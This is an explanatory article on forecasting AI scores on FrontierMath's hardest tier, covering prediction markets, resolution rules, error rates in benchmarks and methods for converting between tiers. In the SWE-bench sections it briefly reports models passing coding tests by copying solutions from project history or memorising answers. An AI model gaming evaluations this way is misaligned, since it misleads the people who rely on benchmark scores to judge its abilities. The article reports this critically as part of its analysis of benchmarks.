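# Forecasting whether an AI model has reached 90 percent on the hardest tier of an expert benchmark

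## What forecasters are asked, and how the test is scored

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers compare AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built it from several hundred unpublished mathematics problems and sorted them into four tiers, with Tier 4 the hardest. Since late 2024, forecasters on public websites have predicted how high AI models will score on it.

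Forecasters may be asked for the probability that the best score on the test, or on a named tier of it, will be at least 90 percent by a certain date. They may instead be asked for a probability on each of several score ranges. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, which covers scores up to the end of 2026, has eight ranges. In May 2026 its users put 30 percent on a best score between 60 and 70 percent, 27 percent on 70 to 80, and 4 percent on 90 or more. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6 percent in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a new model.

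### Reading a price as a probability

Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade with real money. A Yes share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 23 cents corresponds to a probability of about 23 percent. Someone who thinks the true chance is 40 percent expects to make 17 cents on each share at that price, and has reason to keep buying until the price nears 40 cents. According to an unofficial copy of the page, Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* stood at about 23 percent at one point. That price deserves only moderate weight, because one determined buyer could have moved it a long way. Struct, a data site, lists 189 traders and about $6,400 of liquidity (roughly, the money available to take the other side of a trade) for the same question.

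Manifold works in much the same way but with play money. Metaculus has no trading. Its users enter a probability, or a distribution if the question concerns a quantity, and the site combines the entries. In February 2025 Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) showed a combined median of 65.7 percent, with a quarter of the probability below 52 and a quarter above 78.5. The 15 forecasters' combined distribution therefore gave less than a one in four chance of reaching 90 percent, although nobody had asked them about that threshold.

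### The problems

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on it, including professors, International Mathematical Olympiad question writers, and Fields Medalists. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that no model's training data could have contained the solution. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the harder ones take days.

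Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3, the base set, as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems that would suit an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, and Epoch AI added it in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day retreat to finish the set. Each was to bring a problem that tests mastery of a technique from their own research, then rework it with colleagues in neighbouring fields until the strategies that AI models used at the time no longer worked on it. A panel of judges gave a prize for the best problem, and one criterion was how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI models.

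Research in Poland (2025) reported participants' view that no single mathematician could solve all 50 problems. Epoch AI thought that some might stay unsolved by AI for decades, in a passage quoted by *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on an AI system for research mathematics. But the problem writers could test their problems only against the models of early 2025, and a later model with a different approach may quickly solve a problem that those models could not.

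One of the sample problems that Besiroglu and colleagues published concerns a sequence of whole numbers in which a fixed rule produces each term from earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers. The solver has to find a prime p for which the sequence is "p-adically continuous". Roughly, this means that if two positions in the sequence differ by a multiple of a high enough power of p, the terms at those positions also differ by a multiple of a high power of p. Working out which primes have this property takes some theory, but the answer is a single number. Tier 4 answers take the same form, although the sample is older than Tier 4.

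### From an answer to a score

FrontierMath problems require only a final result, which can be a whole number, a matrix, or a formula in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A short script checks the result against the stored answer. Mathematicians normally submit proofs, which other mathematicians have to read. Reviewers also try to make each problem "guessproof", with less than a 1 percent chance that someone who has not done the mathematics will answer correctly. For example, one public problem, as Epoch AI first worded it, had the answer 281718171540.

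One drawback of marking only the final answer, according to the LessWrong essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025), is that problems with numerical answers reward different skills from problems that call for a proof. Its author, a former olympiad medallist, tried o3-mini, a small OpenAI model with a reported 32 percent on FrontierMath, on school competition problems and found it somewhat weaker than the author had been in ninth grade. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, replied that OpenAI had got the 32 percent with far longer reasoning than the public version allows, which explains some of the gap between that score and the author's results. The forecasting question is about the score, so a forecaster who relies on a general sense of how good models are at mathematics may be using the wrong evidence.

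Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes how a test run works. Epoch AI released v2, the second version of the benchmark, on 12 June 2026 to address errors in 42 percent of the problems.

The model receives one problem at a time. It can reason in writing and run Python code. Each piece of code can run for at most 30 seconds, and nothing carries over from one piece to the next. To answer, the model submits a Python function named answer() that takes no input and returns the result. It can use at most 1,000,000 tokens (short chunks of text) per attempt, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Once it reaches 660,000 tokens, it must submit in its next message. The model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, even if most of its reasoning was right.

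According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the page for the benchmark's first version, Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running into the limit. It then reran only some recent strong models, so a chart of scores from before and after that date mixes two sets of test conditions.

Tier 4 v2 has 43 problems. Epoch AI has published two as illustrations and bases official scores only on the other 41, which are private. The first version had 50 problems, 48 of them private. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see some of the private problems. On the first version, it had 28 of them with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. If this access had inflated OpenAI's scores, its models should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them, solving 7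 of the 28 (25 percent) and 11 of the 20 held back (55 percent). With so few problems, the gap may well be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that access inflated the scores.

### Ninety percent is a count

Tier 4 is scored on 41 private problems at one point each, so each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. A model that solves 36 scores 87.8 percent, and one that solves 37 scores 90.2 percent. To reach at least 90 percent in a single run, a model must therefore solve at least 37 problems and miss no more than four. The table gives the same arithmetic for both versions and for the base set, using the problem counts from the v1 page and from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

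| Private set | Problems | Needed for 90 percent | Highest score below 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4, v1 | 48 | 44 (91.7%) | 43 (89.6%) |
| Tier 4, v2 | 41 | 37 (90.2%) | 36 (87.8%) |
| Tiers 1-3, v1 | 290 | 261 (90.0%) | 260 (89.7%) |
| Tiers 1-3, v2 | 285 | 257 (90.2%) | 256 (89.8%) |

On Tier 4 v2, reaching 88, 89 or 90 percent is the same event, so a forecaster who gives 88 a noticeably higher probability than 90 has made a mistake. A single problem separates a score just below the threshold from one just above it, and a model might solve that problem in one run and miss it in the next.

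Epoch AI saw that kind of variation in 2025, when it ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the first version of the tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six of 48 problems in each run, but not the same six, and eight across both runs. GPT-5 Pro therefore scored 13 percent on the usual measure, pass@1, which counts only one submitted answer per problem. It scored 17 percent on pass@2, which allows two attempts per problem and gives credit if either is correct. Across all runs of all models, nine problems, or 19 percent, had been solved at least once. All three percentages were correct, and a careless reader could have taken any of them for "the score".

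Forecasting questions mostly use pass@1, which scores one submitted answer per problem. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* specifies pass@1, and Manifold rules out pass@k (the best of k marked attempts) in the 2026 question because people judge mathematicians by one answer. Pass@1 doesn't limit how much work a system does before it submits. The system in *AI co-mathematician* solved 23 of the 48 problems, then a record, with no cap on tokens or on calls to the underlying model. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither.

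The question is nearly always about the record score, the highest that any system has reached by a given date. One success by one developer is enough to settle it. A record also tends to overstate a system's ability, because the best of many slightly noisy results usually owes something to luck. OpenAI notes, for instance, that the scores in its announcement are each model's highest across the effort levels at which it ran the model.

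The same announcement states that the new model "saturates" Tier 4. A test is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. For example, if one model solves 40 of 41 problems and another solves all 41, a second run could easily reverse the order. At 90 percent, four problems are still left to tell strong models apart. People like to bet on that threshold because it is a round number.

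### The small print

A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide how it is settled. With FrontierMath, it has mattered a good deal whose measurement those rules accept. OpenAI reported 32 percent for o3-mini, while Epoch AI got 11 percent when it tested the public version in its own setup. Two traders argued at length over this in the comments under Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* One held that companies have every incentive to stretch their own results and that scores obtained under different conditions are not comparable. The other thought that OpenAI's number was honest and that a system that thinks for much longer still counts as a system. Both points are fair, but a forecaster who holds either view can lose money by not checking which figure the rules accept.

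Questions can also be unclear about which tier counts. Polymarket's rules refer to 90 percent on "the FrontierMath Exam" without specifying a tier, although Epoch AI reports the base set and Tier 4 separately. A Manifold question about 80 percent had a similar ambiguity until February 2026, when its creator specified that only Tiers 1 to 3 count.

A question may also limit spending. Under the rules of Manifold's 2026 question on Tier 4, a system may not spend more on computing than it would cost to pay people to do equally well. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* sets no such limit. If Epoch AI releases an updated Tier 4 of comparable difficulty, that version will be used to settle the 2026 question. This clause proved to be a sensible precaution. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of its question *What will be the highest scores in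 these AI benchmarks*, which had drawn 143 forecasters, so nobody was proved right or wrong on that part.

Suppose the rules are clear and the question is about Tier 4. When GPT-5.4 Pro set its record in early 2026, it had solved 18 of the 48 private problems, and reaching 90 percent required 44. A forecaster then had to judge whether the next 26 problems would be solved as fast as the first 18, faster, or more slowly because the hardest ones come last. The forecaster also had to estimate how many problems were faulty, since five wrong stored answers would keep even a perfect solver below 90 percent. The same model had scored 50 percent on Tiers 1 to 3, so the forecaster had to decide how well results on the easier tiers predict results on the hardest one.

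## Late 2024 to mid-2025: the belief that faulty items put 90 percent out of reach

The first forecasting questions on FrontierMath appeared within weeks of its release in November 2024, when no model could solve more than 2 percent of it. Tier 4 did not exist yet, so these questions concerned the problems that later became the base set. Manifold user Matthew Barnett asked, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* Another user copied his question on Manifold with a deadline one year earlier, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, and this version stood at 31 percent on 30 November 2024. A third version, Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, drew 293 forecasters and resolved No.

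On other questions, traders forecast the year a score would be reached. In July 2025 the prices on Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* added up to an 83 percent chance of reaching 80 percent by the end of 2027. In the same month, traders gave only a 58 percent chance to a score above 85 by the same date. Taken at face value, the two prices imply a 25 percent chance that the record would end 2027 between 80 and 85. That is a high probability for such a narrow range, and it is what one would expect if traders believed in a barrier just above it. Some of the gap may be noise, since the 80 percent question had only 41 traders. In April 2025 the six traders on Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* gave a 43 percent chance of a date before 2028, so they did not see a firm barrier.

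Traders thought the benchmark's own errors would keep scores below 90 percent. A faulty item is a problem whose statement, stored answer or grader is wrong, so a correct solution may earn no point. One trader on the 2027 question cited a reported error rate of 10 percent, "making it almost impossible that it reaches above 90%", and concluded that 85 would be hard too. This trader proposed a new question about 85 percent of the *solvable* problems, but settling it would require a list of the unsolvable ones. Another trader asked where the 10 percent figure came from and knew of no audit of the answers. An earlier commenter assumed a 5 percent error rate and calculated that a model would need about 90 percent accuracy on the remaining problems, "basically expert level". On Metaculus, "error rate is probably 10%" was listed among the factors that made a high score less likely.

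### The upper limit

The traders' argument has a simple formula behind it. Let e be the error rate, the share of problems that are faulty. Let a be a model's accuracy on the sound problems, and let g be the chance that the grader gives a point on a faulty problem anyway. Then

expected score = (1 − e)a + eg

where (1 − e)a is what the model earns on sound problems and eg is what it earns on faulty ones. With e = 0.10, a = 0.95 and g = 0, the expected score is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. A model that solves 19 out of every 20 sound problems would only just clear the 85 percent line.

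A perfect solver (a = 1) has an expected score of 1 − e + eg, which is the upper limit. Rearranging the formula gives the accuracy required for a given score, a = (score − eg)/(1 − e).

| Error rate (e) | Chance of a point on a faulty item (g) | Upper limit | Accuracy needed for 85 percent | Accuracy needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 95% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| 7% | 0 | 93% | 91.4% | 96.8% |
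| 10% | 0 | 90% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 95% | 88.9% | 94.4% |

The trader who assumed that 5 percent of the problems were faulty had the arithmetic right. If 10 percent were faulty, a model would need to solve every sound problem to score 90 percent, which explains the words "almost impossible".

Even on those assumptions, the wording is a bit too strong for a small test. An error rate of 10 percent is an average, and a particular set may have more or fewer faulty problems. If each of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4 independently had a 10 percent chance of being faulty, the set would contain four or fewer faulty problems about 47 percent of the time, and a perfect solver could then reach 90 percent. The argument is much stronger for a very good model that also misses some of the sound problems.

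### Where the 5, 7 and 10 percent came from

The 5 percent figure came from the benchmark's announcement. Besiroglu and colleagues arranged second reviews for a random subsample of problems and found that about 1 in 20 had an error requiring correction, which they compared to the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled pictures. They did not state the subsample's size there, and the uncertainty in the estimate depends heavily on it. One error in 20 problems would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 25 percent for the true rate, while five errors in 100 would narrow it to roughly 2 to 11 percent.

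Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) gives different figures. It reports that Epoch AI estimated at the original release that 7 percent of problems were erroneous, because of a fatally ambiguous statement or a fault in the answer key or checking script. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent. To be conservative, it assumed that 10 percent were erroneous when calculating how many problems were out of reach.

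So Epoch AI's 10 percent was a safety margin, and nobody had counted that many errors. The traders probably got their 10 percent from somewhere else, though it is unclear where, because their comment was not on the question's Manifold page in mid-December 2024 but was there by 17 September 2025, a month before Epoch AI's article.

In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, which showed that all three figures were far too low. Bad luck in sampling probably doesn't explain the gap. If 42 percent of the problems were faulty in 2024, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem only about three times in 10,000. More likely, the second reviewers missed most of the errors or had a narrower idea of what counts as an error. A reviewer who cannot spend days on a problem may check that the author's argument looks sound without solving the problem independently.

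Other benchmarks show how much the rate depends on who checks the answers and how. Humanity's Last Exam is a large collection of expert-written questions from many fields. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) disputed about 30 percent of the answers in those two subjects. Scale AI, the data company that helped create the exam, then organised its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. It noted that the figure changes if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. With g = 0, the upper limit would be 70 percent on the first count and 82 percent on the second. A forecaster who treated either limit as exact could be wrong by 12 points, apart from any error in judging how good the models are.

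SWE-bench Verified was checked more carefully than most benchmarks. Three experts independently reviewed each of its 500 programming tasks, which come from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. The model has to change the project's code, and hidden tests determine whether the change works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* put the error rate remaining after the review at 5 to 10 percent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found that 59.4 percent of these tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best human or model.

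The faulty tasks in the audit come to 82, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark, even if every task outside the audit is sound. In one of them, the hidden tests call a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the description covers only one.

A forecaster in early 2025 therefore had good reason to treat e as a range, which changes the answer a lot. If a model has 97 percent accuracy on sound problems and g = 0, its expected score reaches 90 percent only if e is 7.2 percent or less. A forecaster who is certain that e is 10 percent would conclude that the model falls short. One who thinks e is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 18 percent, which also averages 10, would see about a one in three chance that the model's expected score reaches 90.

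### Whether errors stay in the test

Errors limit the maximum score only while they remain in the benchmark. In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues announced that they were expanding expert review and a bounty programme for finding errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI wrote that it would update the benchmark periodically, so that the error rate would fall. Traders could have read the first statement on the same page as the 5 percent figure.

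Corrections can also raise existing scores. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two problems in Tier 4. The grader for one problem was faulty, so Epoch AI regraded old answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other problem had an error in its statement. Epoch AI corrected it and gave the problem again to every model with a Tier 4 score above 10 percent, and two of them solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right, which was worth 4.2 percentage points on the 48-problem test with no change to the model.

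Forecasters also have a reason to expect corrections at about the time they matter. When the best model scores 2 percent, a 10 percent error rate in the problems barely affects anyone's conclusions. Once models score 80 percent, half of the remaining failures would come from faulty problems, and developers whose models keep giving the same "wrong" answer will ask for those problems to be checked.

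The wording of a forecasting question can instead preserve the upper limit that faulty items put on scores. On the 2027 question, one trader suggested that the fair basis was the original benchmark with small corrections allowed. The question's creator replied only that the original benchmark counts. Under a strict reading, a corrected version would not count and the old limit would still apply, whereas the trader's reading would remove it. The argument about faulty items therefore depended partly on the resolution criteria, and I suspect few who made it had checked them.

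### Whether a faulty item can still earn a point

The traders also assumed that a model gets nothing on a faulty problem, which was reasonable for FrontierMath. If the stored answer is wrong, a model earns the point only by submitting the same wrong answer, and a lucky guess is very unlikely on guessproof problems. For example, Epoch AI had misstated the public problem with the answer 281718171540. Several models correctly solved the problem as written, but the stored answer was for the intended version.

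But g can be above zero, because a model may read an ambiguous problem the way its author meant it or make the same mistake as the author. Suppose half of the faulty problems are ambiguous, and a model picks the intended reading of these half the time but never gets a point on the other faulty problems. Then g is 0.25, and with an error rate of 10 percent the upper limit rises from 90 to 92.5 percent.

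In programming benchmarks g can be much higher. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a harder replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then examined these and flagged 200 as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Yet the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

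With e = 0.30, no model could have scored above about 70 percent if broken tasks never gave a point. To score 80.3 percent, even a model that solves every sound task must pass 34 percent of the broken ones, and a model that solves 95 percent of the sound tasks must pass 46 percent.

Lenient tests explain part of this. Some tasks count as broken because their tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. A model may do better on these tasks than on sound ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found that leniency was the most common fault. But OpenAI's engineers named it as the main fault in only 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. If a model passed all of those tasks and failed all the other broken ones, its highest possible score would be 75.3 percent, still five points below the record.

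Models must therefore also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or incomplete descriptions, possibly because they had copied or memorized the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' history of code changes. The evidence of memorization is clearest on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the task did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the description and official solution of another task from its ID number alone.

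A "broken" task may still be solvable. A test that requires an unstated function name is unfair, but a model that knows the project's conventions may guess the name. A commenter on the independent audit, who had checked all of SWE-bench Pro, judged 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable. That puts the upper limit between 76 and 85 percent. A score of 80.3 percent falls within that range, so a model could reach it without memorised answers. OpenAI's 30 percent includes tasks that are too easy to pass, so subtracting it from 100 does not give the upper limit.

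Unearned points can also appear on apparently sound tasks. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks and would have rejected many that passed the tests. Maintainers can reject code for poor style as well as wrong behaviour, so not every rejection means a grading error. But the formula treats every point on a sound task as a sign of accuracy, which is too generous for code.

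FrontierMath is much harder to pass by accident or from memory than SWE-bench Pro, because half-finished solutions earn nothing and most of the problems are private. The SWE-bench Pro results show that a high error rate does not necessarily cap scores on a test that is easy to pass in those ways, but they give little reason to expect the same of FrontierMath. For FrontierMath, a g of about zero was probably the best assumption the traders could make.

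### Whether errors fall evenly on easy and hard problems

Faulty problems make up a growing share of models' failures as scores rise. If 10 percent of problems are faulty and g = 0, they account for a fifth of failures at a score of 50 percent and two-thirds at 85 percent. The 59.4 percent that OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified is high partly because it audited only tasks that a strong model often failed. It would be a serious mistake to apply that figure to all 500 tasks, or to assume that the often-failed tasks had the same error rate as the rest.

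Forecasters had run into the problem a few months earlier. In a survey of 421 people at the start of 2025, the median forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of the year was 88 percent, but the result was 80.9 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* doubted that faulty tasks were holding scores down, since the estimated error rate was only 5 to 10 percent and models had solved 87 percent of the tasks at least once. OpenAI later counted 82 faulty tasks, which would limit scores to 83.6 percent if models passed none of them (g = 0), close to the actual result. But models had solved 87 percent between them, so they must have passed some of the faulty tasks. Faulty tasks may well have held the record down, but they did not impose a fixed limit.

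The traders estimated their figures for Tier 4 from an easier set of problems. There was reason to fear that Tier 4 had a higher share of faulty problems, because fewer mathematicians can check research-level problems and models are less help in finding errors. When several models agree on an answer that differs from the stored one, somebody is likely to look into it, but this cannot happen on a problem that none of them can solve. The difference turned out to be small. According to Epoch AI's published counts, the 2026 update corrected or removed 38 percent of the problems in Tier 4 and 43 percent of those in Tiers 1 to 3.

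## July to December 2025: predicting the hardest tier from the easier ones

Epoch AI began Tier 4 once models were making headway on the first three tiers. By April 2025 Glazer, its lead mathematician, had found that o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, could solve around 20 percent of the problems in those tiers, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025) recounts that Epoch AI first tried to collect harder problems by offering mathematicians money for ones of a particular type. Many either did not trust an unfamiliar sender or did not care about the money, so Epoch AI organised a two-day retreat to collect problems faster.

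On the day Epoch AI announced the finished tier in July 2025, the best model was o4-mini, which had solved 3 of the 48 private problems (6.25 percent), as Manifold recorded when it opened a question on the year's best score. Most leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1, scored zero, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025).

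Those scores gave forecasters very little information, because three successes in 48 are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would score zero about one time in 12. The base set was much more informative, with 290 private problems and months of results. Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* that o4-mini had scored between 15 and 19 percent on that set. A forecaster could therefore predict the base-set score first and then convert it into a Tier 4 score, but would need a rule for the conversion.

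### Difference, ratio and logit

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38 percent on the base set and 19 percent on Tier 4. A forecaster could use this pair to predict another model's Tier 4 score by subtracting 19 points from its base-set score (the difference rule) or by halving that score (the ratio rule).

The logit rule also subtracts a fixed amount, but from the logit of the score. The logit of a success rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50 percent, 2.2 at 90 percent and −2.2 at 10 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's two scores have logits of about −0.51 and −1.47, so the gap is 0.96. To apply the rule to another model, a forecaster takes the logit of its base-set score, subtracts 0.96 and converts the result back into a percentage.

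All three rules fit Gemini 3 Pro exactly, but they give very different predictions for other models.

| Score on Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4, difference rule | Tier 4, ratio rule | Tier 4, logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9% | 5% | 4% |
| 38% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 25% | 28% |
| 75% | 56% | 37% | 53% |
| 95% | 76% | 47% | 88% |

The difference rule gives weak models scores below zero and never gives any model more than 81 percent on Tier 4. The ratio rule never gives more than 50 percent, even for a model that solves the whole base set. A forecaster who used either rule with these numbers would have concluded that 90 percent on Tier 4 was impossible, purely because of the choice of rule. Under the logit rule, a model needs about 96 percent on the base set to reach 90 percent on Tier 4.

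### Where the logit rule comes from

The logit rule follows from the simplest item-response model, often called the Rasch model. Psychologists and exam boards use such models to compare people who have taken different tests. Each test-taker has an ability θ and each problem has a difficulty b, both measured on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

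P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b

so the logit of the success rate is ability minus difficulty. Now suppose that every base-set problem has difficulty b₁ and every Tier 4 problem has difficulty b₄. A model of ability θ has a logit of θ − b₁ on the base set and θ − b₄ on Tier 4. Subtracting one from the other gives

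(θ − b₁) − (θ − b₄) = b₄ − b₁

A model's ability cancels out, so the gap depends only on how much harder Tier 4 is and should be the same for weak and strong models. A gap of 1 means the odds of success on Tier 4 are 2.7 times lower.

The rule cannot use a score of zero, because zero has no finite logit. This excluded most of the models tested when Tier 4 launched.

### How the rules did in 2025

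A forecaster in July could have fitted the rules to o4-mini, using 17 percent, the middle of its reported range, as its base-set score. This gives a difference of about 11 points, a ratio of 0.37 and a logit gap of 1.1.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model that reasons at great length, scored 29 percent on the base set and 10 percent on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. The difference rule predicts 18 percent on Tier 4, the ratio rule 11 and the logit rule 12. For Gemini 3 Pro, the predictions are 27, 14 and 16 percent, in the same order, and the actual score was 19. The difference rule was 8 points too high both times, while the logit rule was within 3 points. However, uncertainty about o4-mini's base-set score alone moves the logit rule's prediction for Gemini 3 Pro between 15 and 19 percent.

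Gemini 3 Pro's scores are slightly too low because Epoch AI marked three Tier 4 problems and ten base-set problems as wrong when errors in the connection to the model persisted after at least ten retries each. If the model had solved all 13, the logit gap would be 0.74 instead of 0.96.

Manifold's traders expected a similar level. On 30 October, when the record was 13 percent, they gave a 50 percent chance that the best Tier 4 score by the end of the year would be between 10 and 20 percent, and a 28 percent chance that it would be between 20 and 30 percent. By 13 December, those chances were 61 and 22 percent.

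### How they did in 2026

The rules did worse once models became stronger. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on the base set and 38 percent on Tier 4 in Epoch AI's tests of early 2026. The three rules, fitted to Gemini 3 Pro, give predicted Tier 4 scores of 31, 25 and 28 percent. Even the most accurate, the difference rule, was more than 6 points too low.

The most useful list of paired scores for the corrected problems in v2 is in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, from strongest to cheapest. A company's own table deserves some caution, but this one's scores for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, match the 87 and 88 percent reported independently in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

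GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score is less certain. OpenAI reports 72.5 percent. That equals 29 out of 40 and is not a possible score on 41 problems, so one problem probably went unscored. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75 percent, based on Epoch AI's results.

The table below compares scores only within a version, because the corrections changed the problems. The scores for GPT-5 come from Aigazine, a small news site.

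| Version | Model | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 | Difference (points) | Ratio | Logit gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | 19 | 0.36 | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.2) |
| v1 | GPT-5 | 32% | 13% | 20 | 0.39 | 1.2 (0.3 to 2.1) |
| v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | 19 | 0.50 | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.7) |
| v1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | 13 | 0.75 | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) |
| v2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 79% | 59% | 20 | 0.74 | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.6) |
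| v2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 56% | 24 | 0.70 | 1.1 (0.5 to 1.8) |
| v2 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 68% | 17 | 0.80 | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.7) |
| v2 | GPT-5.5 | 85% | 73% | 13 | 0.85 | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.6) |
| v2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 83% | 6 | 0.93 | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.4) |
| v2 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | −1 | 1.01 | −0.1 (−1.1 to 0.9) |

None of the three measures stays constant. On v2 the logit gap falls from about 1 for the weaker models to roughly zero for Fable 5, which did as well on Tier 4 as on the base set.

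When fitted to GPT-5.5, the rules predict 76 to 79 percent on Tier 4 for Sol, which scored 83, and 74 to 75 percent for Fable 5, which scored 88. The choice of rule matters much less here than the assumption that GPT-5.5's gap carries over to other models, but it does affect whether a model is predicted to reach 90 percent. With GPT-5.5's numbers, even a perfect base-set score gives only 87 percent on Tier 4 under the difference rule and 85 under the ratio rule, while the logit rule predicts 90 percent on Tier 4 at a base-set score of about 95. Fable 5 came within one problem of 90 percent on Tier 4 with a base-set score of 87.

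### How much of the change could be chance

The intervals in the table are wide because Tier 4 has so few problems. If a model solves s problems and misses f, the standard error of its logit is approximately √(1/s + 1/f). Fable 5 solved 36 Tier 4 problems and missed five, so the sum under the root is 1/36 + 1/5, or 0.23. The base set adds 0.03 to that sum, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.5, and the 95 percent interval extends about 1.0 in each direction. Most of the uncertainty comes from the five missed problems. If Fable 5 had missed three more, its gap would have been 0.5, like Sol's.

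A constant gap of 0.8 falls within every interval in the table. If that were the true gap, we would expect Fable 5 to solve about 31 of the 41 problems, and to solve 36 or more about 4 percent of the time. Such a high score is unlikely for a model chosen in advance, but less surprising for the most extreme of six. But all the models on v2 faced the same problems, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals imply. The gap also shrinks fairly steadily as scores rise, on both versions. The evidence somewhat favors a real decline but is not conclusive.

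### Why the gap would shrink

The derivation assumed that all problems within a tier are equally hard, which is clearly false for the base set. Suppose half of the problems in the base set have difficulty −2 and the other half have difficulty 2, the same as every Tier 4 problem.

| Ability | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 74% | 50% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 0.7 |

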